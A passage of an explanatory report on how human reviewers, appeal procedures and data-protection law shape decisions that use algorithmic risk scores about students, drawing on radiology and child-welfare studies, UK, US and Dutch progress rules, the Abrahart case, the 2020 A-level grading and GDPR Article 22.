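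The correct score was only a forecast, so departing from the displayed score didn't necessarily make a decision better. The workers had also heard the call, which the model never used, and could look up the original records, which still held the correct data. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't tell how much each of these helped. They point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that people hired later might be less able to spot a bad score.

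A tutor who checks the data could catch similar faults. For example, the mathematics student had no card for the system to scan in his first semester. A tutor wouldn't have needed to know anything about his private life or be good at forecasting to correct his record.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent, is easy to make. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 0.25. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that triples the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. The AI has analyzed the same X-ray, and its prediction on its own would also triple the odds. If the AI is responding only to the same shadow, the chance is still 43%. If the radiologist treats the prediction as separate evidence and triples the odds again, they become 2.25, or a 69% chance.

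The same radiologist might also give the AI too little weight, which would bring the estimate back down and partly cancel out the other mistake. But if the AI had detected something the radiologist missed, giving it too little weight would only do harm.

A tutor could make a similar mistake with Student A, who has a 68% risk of failing. The tutor remembers that Student A missed several seminars and decides that this doubles the odds of failing, which would raise the risk to 81%. But the 68% is already based on Student A's attendance, so the absences should not change it.

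Holstein and colleagues warn that a participant in their house-price experiment who knew the model lacked the type of heating might adjust the price too much. Heating type was one of the best single predictors of price, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other features already carried most of the same information. The researchers saw no sign of overadjustment, but the experiment was a weak test because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating.

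A list of the model's features would help a tutor with the empty chair, but not always with a parent's illness. The illness isn't on the list, but the attendance figure may already reflect it, as in the earlier example where knowing about a student's caring responsibilities didn't change the forecast.

### Moving stories

A reviewer may also be swayed by how well someone tells a story. Suppose two students each lost 20 hours of work in the week before a deadline. One describes holding her father's hand during a night in the emergency department, and the other writes "family issues". A tutor may well excuse the first and penalize the second, although they lost the same amount of time.

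How often a moving story leads tutors to make a worse decision remains an open question. The experiments above don't measure this because they used lists of house features, such as bathrooms and heating systems, and X-rays with clinical histories, none of which included a plea for sympathy.

Leniency can also be reasonable when the forecast is right, as with a carer's late penalty. Lee and colleagues describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia judges who saw risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. If the only aim is to predict who will reoffend, this leniency may be a mistake. But a judge may reasonably think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, and the score doesn't measure blame.

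### Following the score when time is short

People can also rely on a score too much. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the standard term "automation bias" for following a system's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. A reviewer may do nothing because the system didn't flag a problem, or act on a mistaken flag without checking it. Earlier research on pilots and doctors suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, while having to answer to others for a decision makes it less likely.

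A tutor who has three hours to review 60 flagged students can spend three minutes on each. That is enough time to read a score and approve an email, but not to phone a student and ask about a parent's illness.

A person who checks each recommendation may also miss the worst ones. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

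Reviewers can become less likely to overrule a tool over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but 12% by the second year. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled.

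The fall could mean the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right, or that they had started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, which is reassuring, but so crude a measure might not reveal most missed clots. A university whose tutors' overrides fell from 30% to 12% would have the same difficulty, and would need someone to re-examine a sample of the cases the tutors had approved.

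The opposite problem is "algorithm aversion", where people stop using a model after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found this in forecasting tasks, including one where people predicted how well students would do in an MBA program. Automation bias appears mostly in tasks where somebody could already find out the answer, such as whether a patient has a disease. Reviewing a student can involve both kinds of task, such as predicting whether Student A will pass and checking whether the parent was in the hospital last week.

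### Uneven leniency

Reviewers may give some groups the benefit of the doubt more often than others. A bail reform in Kentucky used risk scores to recommend a decision for each defendant. Lee and colleagues report that judges overrode the recommendation to set harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. So the racial gap grew partly because individual judges treated defendants differently, and partly because of where the defendants lived.

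Human judgement had the opposite effect in Allegheny County. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and call workers reduced it to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers there were less willing to overrule the score for poorer neighborhoods. These studies don't show why the results in Kentucky and Allegheny County differed so much, so we can't safely assume that tutors will make decisions fairer or less fair.

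A reviewer can be more lenient with one group than another even if every override is correct. For example, suppose two groups of 100 flagged students each include 20 who shouldn't have a flag. A tutor removes the flag from 16 of the 20 in the first group but only 8 of the 20 in the second, perhaps because students in the first group are more comfortable talking about their problems. All 24 overrides are correct, but 12 students in the second group still have an undeserved flag, compared with 4 in the first. The model alone would have left 20 in each group. A university that measured only the accuracy of the overrides would miss this difference.

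### Which findings apply to students

The evidence from Allegheny County is a fairly good reason to let tutors correct mistakes in a student's record. The task is similar, since a tutor can compare the score with the original data and with what the student says. But call workers make these decisions all day, so they have more practice than a tutor who reviews flagged students twice a year. They may also be especially alert to a score that is too low, because a child could get hurt. Tutors may be less suspicious of a low score, because people don't usually report a student who is quietly struggling.

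The radiologists' gain from clinical histories is harder to apply to tutoring. A radiologist receives the history with the X-ray, usually written by someone with medical training, whereas a tutor has to ask the student, who decides how much to reveal. The student's account is also likely to be more useful for deciding on a late penalty than for predicting a result.

Double-counting could be a bigger problem for students than for houses, because illness and caring duties often affect attendance and marks. But the admissions officers' apparent indifference to the score may not carry over. They were experienced, had a full application to read, and used the score only as a rough guide to which applications to look at early. A tutor who has three minutes per student and must justify every override to a manager would probably follow the score much more closely.

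A university could test its own tutors' predictions at little cost. Before tutors see the risk score, it could ask them to write down whether they expect each student to pass, then ask again after they have seen it. At the end of the year, an analyst could compare both answers and the score with the results. This would show whether tutors and the model make different mistakes, which Soland's percentages don't show, and whether seeing the score makes tutors more accurate or just more likely to agree with it.

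## How a student's circumstances enter through claims and appeals

A tutor who never asks Student A about the missed classes may never hear about the parent's illness, but Student A can raise it without being asked. Many universities let students report illness or another serious event on a form and ask for it to be considered in an academic decision, and some rules on funding and progress allow something similar. Someone at the institution then decides how much difference the information should make.

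### Three procedures

| | Extenuating circumstances claim (England and Wales) | Appeal over federal aid (United States) | Binding study advice (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event affects an assessment or attendance | Grades or completed credits fall below the college's standard | Too few credits in the first year |
| Who raises it | The student | The student, if the college allows appeals | The university has to consider circumstances, but usually learns of them from the student |
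| Facts that count | Mostly unexpected events beyond the student's control, including new caring duties | A relative's death, the student's own injury or illness, "other special circumstances" | Illness, disability, pregnancy, special family circumstances, some student board work |
| Proof | Anything from the student's own statement to a doctor's letter | An account of what went wrong and what has changed, often with documents | Depends on the university |
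| Who decides | A member of staff, a panel or an exam board | The college | The university's board, or staff acting for it |
| What can change | A deadline, a penalty, an exam date, sometimes which marks count | Aid resumes, sometimes under a study plan | The student may stay, or the decision may wait a year |

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. Universities write their own rules on extenuating circumstances, but the OIA's *Requests for additional consideration* (2020) describes what it regards as good practice. Universities are likely to accept serious short-term illness, a flare-up of a long-term condition, the death of a close relative or unexpected caring responsibilities. They can usually reject claims about colds, house moves, printer failures and poor time management.

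Caring duties that began before the course generally don't count either, although the OIA thinks it may be fair to consider them if they have changed or had a bigger effect than the student expected. A student who has looked after a disabled brother since school might therefore have a weaker claim than one whose mother fell ill last month, even if both spend 15 hours a week caring.

The amount of proof should depend on what the student is asking for. In the OIA's view, a student's own statement is evidence, and it may be enough for a short extension. A student who wants to repeat a year may have to provide more. Universities generally shouldn't respond by adding marks, because nobody knows what the student would otherwise have scored. They more often extend a deadline, cancel a late penalty or offer another attempt at an exam.

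American students can lose federal grants and loans if they fall behind. Under the US Department of Education's *Satisfactory academic progress* regulation (34 CFR 668.34), colleges must regularly check each student's GPA and pace. On most undergraduate programs, the pace has to be fast enough for the student to finish within 150% of the normal length of the degree:

pace = credits completed / credits attempted ≥ 1 / 1.5, or about 67%

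Suppose a student completes 15 credits in the fall, then gets sick and withdraws from all 15 in the spring. If the college counts the spring courses as attempted, the student's pace is 15/30, or 50%. To get back to 67%, the student would have to pass all of the next 15 credits, and may have no aid to pay for them.

A college that checks progress after every payment period (usually a term) can give such a student a warning and one more term of aid without an appeal. After that, or at a college that checks less often, the student has to appeal, and colleges can choose whether to allow appeals. In the appeal, the student must explain why they fell behind and what has changed that will let them make progress by the next check. George Washington University also asks for supporting documents and a form that an academic adviser has reviewed (*Appeals for Satisfactory Academic Progress*). A committee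 then decides the appeal and may consult deans, professors or physicians.

The requirement to say what has changed is awkward for a long-term carer. At an American college, Student A could argue that the parent's illness was a special circumstance, but couldn't say that it was over. Student A might still point to a new arrangement, such as taking fewer courses or sharing the care with an aunt. The college can also restore aid under an academic plan that would bring the student up to the standard by a set date.

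Dutch universities can make first-year students leave a course by issuing a binding negative study advice. Under the Dutch Higher Education and Research Act, the university must first warn the student, allow time for improvement and give the student a chance to speak. It may then dismiss a student with too few credits only if it considers them unsuitable for the course after taking their personal circumstances into account. The law makes the university responsible for considering those circumstances, but it can't consider an illness it hasn't heard about, so students usually have to tell a study adviser in good time. A student who is dismissed can appeal to the university's examination appeals board.

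The same illness would therefore be assessed differently in each country. In England, Student A would have to show that it affected an essay. An American college would also want to know whether Student A was likely to recover academically, and a Dutch university would have to decide whether the missing credits meant that Student A was on the wrong course. A student with indefinite caring responsibilities could easily meet the English and Dutch tests but fail the American one.

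### Student A's late essay

Suppose Student A is at an English university that follows the OIA's guidance and deducts five marks for each day an essay is late. Student A's parent goes into hospital on a Monday, and Student A has an essay due that Thursday. Student A spends the week at the hospital and hands in the essay the following Monday, four days late. The tutor gives it 58, but the penalty reduces this to 38, which is a fail.

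An extension request made on the first Monday might not have been decided in time. The OIA wants universities to decide urgent requests as soon as possible, but its normal limit is 14 days, and the essay was due in three.

Student A instead fills in a form after the deadline and attaches a letter from the hospital, which doesn't require a tutor's permission. The university shouldn't normally ask for separate proof that the parent's illness affected Student A, because it can assume that a sudden, serious illness would. The person who decides should have had no significant earlier dealings with Student A that might influence the decision. That person doesn't need to be a lecturer, since the main questions are whether the event happened and what effect it was likely to have.

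If the claim succeeds, the university cancels the penalty and the mark goes back to 58. It doesn't go up to 64, even if that is what Student A used to get.

Student A's other late assignment is harder to judge. It was due three weeks later, when the parent was back at home, and Student A handed it in one day late. The university might accept a supporting statement from Student A's personal tutor, or it might decide that the caring had no obvious effect on this assignment and refuse.

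Student A could appeal against a refusal on grounds such as the university having overlooked part of the claim, reached an unreasonable decision or given no reasons. If the appeal and any further review failed, the university should confirm this in a letter within 28 days. Student A would then have 12 months to complain to the OIA, though the module might be long over by then.

A late claim can fail even when the facts are strong. In one of the OIA's examples, a student applies six days late after their uncle dies and they have to look after their siblings while their mother is abroad. The university accepts the claim. In another, a student with shoulder pain applies six weeks late, having just found out that they failed two exams. The university rejects the claim without considering whether the pain affected the results.

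A successful claim may lower Student A's risk score only a little. If the five assignments count equally, cancelling a 20-mark penalty raises the average from 51 to 55, which lowers the risk of failing from 68% to 60% under the made-up formula in the first section. The model still counts two late assignments because the upload times have not changed. That may be right for a forecast, since a student who is still caring for a parent may well be late again. But it would be unreasonable for a rule that sends a formal warning after two late assignments to count one that the university has just excused.

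### How many students appeal

In the years before the OIA published its guidance, around a quarter of the complaints it received were about how universities had handled students' claims about their circumstances. Such disputes are therefore common, but the figure doesn't show how often universities reject claims, because many students whose claims fail may never complain.

A success rate can also hide the students who don't apply. Suppose 100 students at a college lose their aid because of illness. If 40 of them appeal and 32 succeed, the college can report a success rate of 80%, although 68 of the 100 students still have no aid.

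The best figures here on the American rules come from California. John Burton Advocates for Youth's *Satisfactory Academic Progress and its Impact on Community College Students* (2025) summarizes an earlier report by the same advocacy group, which found that nearly one in four first-year, low-income students at the state's community colleges failed to meet the progress standards for financial aid. Only 13% of those who failed were still enrolled with aid in their third term. The group's follow-up to that earlier report, *The Overlooked Obstacle Part 2* (2023), reports that many students who lose aid never return. An appeal that succeeds the following year may be too late for them.

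The 2025 report also uses newer data on students who started between 2015 and 2019, about 580,000 of whom received financial aid. Even among Pell Grant recipients who graduated within three years and hadn't been in foster care, 23% fell below the GPA standard at some point and 38% didn't keep the grant.

The standard does identify struggling students. Among similar students who never graduated from a community college in the state, only 23% kept their GPA above it, although some of the others may have transferred and graduated elsewhere. But students can fall below the standard and still finish on time, which is a good reason to let them explain what went wrong.

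Former foster youth did worse. Of those who never graduated, 12% maintained the GPA standard. John Burton Advocates for Youth acknowledges that its data doesn't show why students failed to keep their aid. Some may have lost an appeal and others may never have applied for aid again, so nobody can calculate an appeal success rate from these figures.

Some evidence suggests that the students who appeal aren't a representative group. According to Minnesota State's *Satisfactory Academic Progress (SAP) Project*, one college reviewed its data on students on academic suspension and found that students of color and students who were the first in their families to go to college used the appeal process less than others did. A group that appeals less often will get its aid back less often, even if colleges grant the same share of appeals from every group.

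### Students who never make a claim

On its web page *Requests for additional consideration of personal circumstances*, the adjudicator OIA reports seeing many complaints from students who had personal difficulties but didn't seek support or use the procedure when they should have. Not knowing about the procedure isn't normally a good reason for a late claim, as long as the university has publicized it. This is understandable, because otherwise anyone could get around the deadline by saying they hadn't heard of it. But a student whose mother has just had a stroke is unlikely to look up the procedure.

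Reminders can help, especially if a university looks at which students aren't making claims. In an OIA example, a university notices that its international students make unusually few claims but submit unusually many appeals about problems they could have raised earlier. It works with the students' union and international societies to explain the procedure. If the university had counted only claims, it might have concluded that its international students had fewer problems.

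Some students know about the procedure but can't get the evidence. A student with a stomach bug often recovers before a doctor can see them, and many British family doctors won't issue a certificate for an illness that lasts less than seven days. Some students can't afford the fee for a certificate or a translation. A letter that a doctor writes weeks later may only repeat what the patient said, so the university can reasonably give it less weight.

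The OIA suggests that universities look at symptoms and their effects without insisting on a diagnosis, since a student may be waiting months to see a specialist. It says they can also accept a letter from a counsellor, a tutor or a domestic violence service. Once a university knows that a student has a condition that comes and goes, it shouldn't normally ask for new medical evidence at every flare-up. The student with Crohn's disease could then rest during the November flare-up without having to visit a doctor for evidence.

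Carers face an additional problem because the medical evidence is about somebody else. Student A's parent may not want the university to have a letter about their cancer. The university can instead ask for evidence of the effect on Student A, or look at the letter and record only that it has done so.

Other students have the evidence but are afraid to use it. To make a claim, a student who has kept a disability or family problem private has to reveal it, usually at a bad time. A student nurse may also worry that a claim about depression will cast doubt on her fitness to practise. The OIA says that this won't normally happen, but that it might if her health problem could put patients at risk and she wasn't managing it properly. A cautious student could take this as a reason to say nothing, which would be worse for her and possibly for the patients.

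Universities can reduce this fear by limiting who sees a claim and by using student numbers instead of names. A rule that an adviser must look at the form first, like George Washington University's, increases the fear for a student who doesn't want to tell the adviser. But it may also improve the form, because the adviser can point out that the student has forgotten to say what has changed.

### When nobody believes the student

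The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury doesn't believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

A panel can mistakenly disbelieve a student without doing him a testimonial injustice. Suppose a student with a history of depression says he was in hospital on the day of an exam. The panel does him a testimonial injustice if it doubts him because it thinks depressed people exaggerate, but not if it doubts him because the hospital's letter gives a different date, even if the hospital mistyped the date and he was telling the truth.

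General suspicion is harder to classify. In an earlier made-up example, most of the students who claimed to be carers to escape a penalty were lying. A panel that knew this could reasonably want some evidence for every such claim. It would need a separate reason to be more suspicious of men than of women. "Men don't usually look after their parents" would be a poor reason, because it doesn't show that the men who say they do are lying.

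The OIA's guidance gives an example of good practice in which a student leaves an abusive partner shortly before exams. The student has seen a doctor about stress in the past, but not recently, and hasn't contacted any support service, so their only evidence is their own statement. The university could easily have disbelieved the student, but it accepts the statement and moves the exams to the resit period. It also refers the student to counselling and a domestic violence charity.

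The OIA advises that students should normally get the benefit of the doubt when they face serious circumstances that very probably affected their work. This seems right here, since the student gains only a later exam and still has to pass it. Accepting a false claim would do the university little harm, but a student whose claim was true would be penalized by a refusal for having escaped in a hurry.

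A stricter university could have refused this claim without anyone thinking the student was lying, simply by requiring an independent document with every claim. Fricker's concept doesn't fit such a refusal very well, because a rule that applies to everyone needn't come from prejudice. But the result for the student would be the same, and such a rule does the most harm to people whose problems leave no paperwork.

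Fricker also describes "hermeneutical injustice", in which people are at a disadvantage because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experiences. The child who cooks for a sick mother and doesn't think of it as caring is in a similar position, except that the concept exists and the child hasn't come across it. A student with undiagnosed depression may likewise blame missed deadlines on laziness. Neither can make a convincing claim, even to a fair panel. This is one reason for the OIA's advice to look carefully at why a student has only recently obtained evidence of an older problem.

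### The Abrahart case

Staff can also believe a student and still do too little. Natasha Abrahart was a physics student at the University of Bristol who had depression and social anxiety disorder. The High Court's *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024) describes her second year in detail and notes that the university never suggested her difficulties weren't genuine.

A compulsory module included an interview after each of five experiments, and a group presentation to other students in a lecture theatre. At the first interview, in October 2017, Abrahart didn't say a word. She missed the next three and got zero for those experiments.

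In December, the senior tutor noted what looked like "panic and anxiety issues". He asked the student to see a doctor or counsellor as a step towards a Disability Support Summary, the document in which Bristol sets out what a disabled student needs. He and the lecturer in charge of the module discussed giving her written questions in advance, but in January the lecturer wrote that he didn't want to adapt the procedure "without any 'official' reason". In February, the senior tutor contacted Disability Services for her. They emailed her to ask for more information and an appointment, but she didn't reply.

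The student administration manager learned later that month that Abrahart had had suicidal thoughts and had attempted suicide. The manager took her to the health service but didn't tell the senior tutor about the attempt. In March the manager sent Abrahart an extenuating circumstances form and suggested that she would need a doctor's letter. Abrahart took her own life on 30 April 2018, the day of the presentation.

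Her father sued, and in 2022 a county court found that the university had discriminated against her and failed to make the reasonable adjustments that the Equality Act 2010 requires for disabled students. It awarded £50,000 in damages, plus funeral expenses, but dismissed a negligence claim. The High Court rejected the university's appeal in 2024.

The university argued that speaking about experiments is a core skill for a physicist. Universities don't have to adjust a "competence standard", which is the level of ability that a course tests, but they may have to adjust how they test it. Bristol's documents didn't list spoken presentation among the skills this module assessed. The court accepted that the interviews were meant to test whether students understood their experiments, which Abrahart could have shown in writing.

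The university also argued that it needed expert evidence before changing an assessment, both to be fair to other students and because the wrong change might make things worse. It said the student hadn't engaged with the process that would have produced this evidence. The county court judge answered that she hadn't engaged because of her disability, and criticized the university for referring her to more strangers when she couldn't talk to strangers. In the High Court, Mr Justice Linden added that a university's procedures are subject to the law, so following them is no defence if the procedures needed adjusting.

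An extenuating circumstances claim might eventually have led the university to change her marks, but in the meantime she would still have faced the interviews or a zero for missing them. Linden thought the chance of a later correction might have been little comfort to someone whose main problem was anxiety.

The judgment doesn't require universities to act on every student's word. Linden wrote that evidence and due process are important, and that it will often be reasonable to check what a disabled person says. But he also wrote that "what a disabled person says and/or does is evidence", and that in an urgent or severe case it may be enough. He accepted that another court could have reached a different view on the same facts.

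The case also gives some idea of how much a university has to know. One of the breaches depended on whether staff should have realized that Abrahart's condition was likely to be long-term. The county court held that they should have realized this in October 2017, but Linden found that it hadn't given adequate reasons. He settled on 13 February 2018, by which time the problem had lasted more than three months and staff knew she felt unable to ask for help. Several months of missed interviews can therefore be enough to show a long-term disability, though a single silent interview may not be.

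Commentators have drawn different lessons from the case. *The importance of reasonable adjustments*, a note on the Higher Education Policy Institute's website, lists knowledge, evidence and competence standards among the main lessons. Burin and Atrey (2024), in *Unleashing the anticipatory reasonable adjustment duty*, emphasize that the duty is anticipatory, so universities should plan for disabled students before any particular student asks. A physics department could do this by letting every student choose between a spoken interview and written answers, unless the module tests speaking.

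None of this would directly help Student A, because the duty to make adjustments covers disabled students but not students who care for a disabled relative. Student A would still have to rely on the university's own procedure.

### Self-certification and extensions for everyone

Some universities let students self-certify, or report a short illness without medical evidence. The OIA supports this and points out that most employers allow it too. Self-certification saves doctors from writing letters about illnesses that need no treatment, and it helps students who can't get an appointment or pay for a certificate.

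Students may invent illnesses. The Friday peak in illness absence at English schools suggests that some people exaggerate or invent illness. The OIA warns that students may use claims to spread out difficult assessments, but it gives no figure for how often they do. The safeguards it suggests include a yearly limit on self-certified claims and a requirement to report the illness on the day. A university might also refuse self-certification from students who have completed the exam, since those who think it went badly have a strong reason to say they were ill.

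Suppose 100 students on a large course are ill before a deadline. If the university requires a doctor's letter, 60 of them get an extension, along with 5 healthy students who persuaded a doctor to write one. If it lets students self-certify, all 100 get an extension, but so do 50 healthy students. Self-certification therefore helps 40 more sick students but also gives extensions to 45 more healthy ones. It is the better policy if refusing a sick student is more than 45/40, or about 1.1, times as bad as giving an extension to a healthy one.

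That is probably true for a three-day extension. A healthy student who makes a false claim gains three days, while a sick student who is refused may fail the module. If a claim could decide a degree result, false claims would matter more and probably be more common, so it makes sense to ask for evidence. The OIA's advice follows the same pattern.

A limit on the number of claims is a crude safeguard, because some people are ill three times in a year. In one of the OIA's examples, a student has already self-certified for two missed exams, which is the limit, and then asks for a coursework extension without evidence. The university refuses, but sends the student to a personal tutor, who finds that the student needs help with study skills. If the student really was ill, the university made the wrong decision because of the limit. The conversation with the tutor was useful, but the university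 could have arranged it and still granted the extension.

A university could avoid judging students' honesty by giving everyone some flexibility. It might, for example, let each student hand in two assignments a year up to two days late, with no penalty and no need to give a reason. Student A's essay would then have lost 10 marks instead of 20 and passed with 48, without Student A having to tell anyone about the parent. Student B would get the same allowance, but a two-day delay gives Student B little advantage, and the university doesn't have to work out which of them deserves it.

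The free extensions would also save staff time. If a university receives 6,000 claims a year and each takes 20 minutes, staff spend 2,000 hours on them. If the extensions replaced half of these claims, staff would have 1,000 more hours for students with serious problems.

The OIA recommends that universities act without individual claims when something like a strike or an epidemic affects most students, but it warns that this will help some students less than others. A student who uses a scribe may not have one for an online exam at home, and a delayed exam may be harder for someone whose health is getting worse. A student might also use both free extensions for convenience in October and then get flu in November. Universities would therefore still need a claims procedure. Late work can also cause problems, because tutors may have to delay feedback to the whole class, and a student who puts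 off two essays may end up writing three at once.

Some evidence on looser rules comes from California, though it concerns financial aid rather than deadlines. The California College Promise Grant has more flexible progress standards than the federal Pell Grant, and more than 95% of recipients kept it, even among students who never graduated from a community college in the state. John Burton Advocates for Youth argues that this supports continued enrollment and recommends making other aid programs more flexible. But the figure doesn't show that flexibility helps students finish. These students didn't graduate, and nobody has compared them with similar students under a stricter rule.

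The group also suggests that colleges accept a student's own statement when documents are hard to get. A college that tried this could later ask a random sample of those students for evidence, to estimate roughly how many claims were false. Missing evidence would not prove a claim false, since a student who had flu in November and never saw a doctor would have nothing to show in January.

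## What a human review needs in order to change a decision

In the late-essay example, Student A's claim could succeed because the person who read it learned about the parent's illness and could cancel the penalty. Suppose the university plans to withdraw Student A for attending only 62% of classes, but promises that a member of staff will review the decision first. The reviewer might be able to find out why Student A missed classes and stop the withdrawal, or might only be able to check that the attendance figure is correct.

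| What the reviewer does | Question | Likely result for Student A |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the data | Did Student A really attend only 62% of classes? | Withdrawal goes ahead |
| Checks the procedure | Is 62% below the threshold, and did the warnings go out? | Withdrawal goes ahead |
| Reviews the decision | Why did Student A miss classes, and is withdrawal right in view of that? | Withdrawal may not go ahead |

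Checking the data would have helped the mathematics student who had no card to scan, but a reviewer could check every figure and never hear about the parent. The University of Gloucestershire promises that a person will be involved in any significant action, and that promise would be compatible with all three rows of the table.

To take circumstances into account, a reviewer needs to learn facts that aren't in the record, usually by asking the student. The reviewer also needs enough time to look into the case and the authority to change the outcome. A weakness in any of these can limit how much the others help. Suppose 100 students with good reasons for their absences face withdrawal. If the reviewer speaks to 70 of them, has time to look properly into half of those cases, and has the authority to change the outcome in 80% of the cases examined, only 28 students get a different decision.

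Reviewers should also have to give reasons. A note such as "Withdrawal cancelled, personal circumstances" is too vague for anyone to check. "Cares for a parent about 15 hours a week, absences match hospital appointments" gives a colleague enough detail to judge whether the exception was sensible and to treat the next carer the same way.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, needed another way to award grades, including for A levels, which decide most university places. Its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes what it did.

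For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got, and ranked the students within each grade. At least two teachers signed off these judgements, and the head of the school declared them correct.

A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It used the school's past results in that subject, adjusted for how that year's students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. In larger groups, exam boards gave students the predicted grades in rank order. For small groups, generally fewer than 15 students, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

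Ofqual had good reasons not to use teachers' grades alone. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimates were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Teachers were better at ranking students, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and the actual results. Teachers' 2020 grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Students with strict teachers would have lost out to equally able students with more generous ones.

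The model had no information about what had happened to a particular student. A teacher could take a student's circumstances into account in the ranking, but moving one student up meant moving another down. Suppose the model predicts 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds for a class of 20. One student did badly the previous year because of glandular fever, has since recovered, and would probably have got an A. Her teacher knows this and ranks her third, so she gets a B. If the teacher had ranked her second, she would have got an A and another student would have got a B instead, because the class would still have had only two As, whatever the teacher knew about her.

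Ofqual also told schools not to disclose their grades or rankings to students or parents, so that nobody could pressure teachers. The precaution was understandable, but it meant that students couldn't spot a judgement based on incomplete information and correct it in time.

Leaving out illness sometimes helped students. Ofqual assumed that everyone would have sat all their exams, although in a normal year some would have been too ill.

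When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That may be good for a forecast, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. In 2020, 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's grade. With about 718,000 A-level entries, roughly 26,000 grades differed from the teacher's by more than that.

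Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any group. Its *Annex Q* (2020) compares students by socioeconomic status and finds similar adjustments overall. The differences between teachers' grades and final grades were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. These comparisons are useful, but the average for a group can be fair even if the student ranked third got the wrong grade.

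At first, a school could appeal only if it had submitted the wrong data or the exam board had made a mistake in using it. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also let schools argue that their past results were a poor guide to this year's, for example because a boys' school had started to admit girls. The government then promised that students could use their mock exam results, but Ofqual published rules for this and suspended them on the same day. Students could not appeal against a teacher's grade or ranking. None of these grounds allowed a student to explain that they had been ill the year before and show what they could do now.

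Students could also take the exam in the autumn to show what they could do, but this would have been too late for most courses starting in September. Ofqual urged universities to be flexible.

Exam boards issued the A-level grades on 13 August. After four days of protest, Ofqual stopped using the calculated grades as final results. Each student instead got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

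The change gave many students a better grade, but nobody had reviewed their cases. The student ranked third would now get her A if her teacher had predicted one, and so would students whose teachers had been too generous. A student whose teachers didn't know about an illness might gain nothing.

Many thousands of teachers had taken part in the process, but only before the model produced a grade. After that, nobody who knew the student could use that knowledge to change the grade.

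### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes on its own. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Withdrawing a student would almost certainly be significant enough, but sending a friendly email probably wouldn't be.

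Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

The right to express a point of view is especially important for Student A because it lets the student report something that isn't in the data. It doesn't determine how much the parent's illness should count, so a university could listen carefully and still withdraw Student A.

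A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person is involved. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score that a university buys from a supplier might count as an automated decision if staff nearly always withdraw the students it puts in the red category.

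Regulators can impose large penalties for breaking the rule. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch authority's finding that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that the drivers lost their income from Uber as a result. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority holds that a human review must be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed, so the courts may disagree.

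The GDPR may also change. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on amendments in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

### The United Kingdom's replacement rules

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organizations can now make most significant decisions this way if they give people information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision.

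The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive categories. A significant decision that uses such data can be solely automated only if the person has given explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. A university that added a disability field to an automatic withdrawal system would face a harder legal test than one that used attendance alone.

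The ICO, the data protection regulator, sets out what counts as meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Someone who only designs the system or enters the data doesn't count either. By this standard, the teachers who submitted rankings in 2020 were probably not meaningfully involved in the calculated grades.

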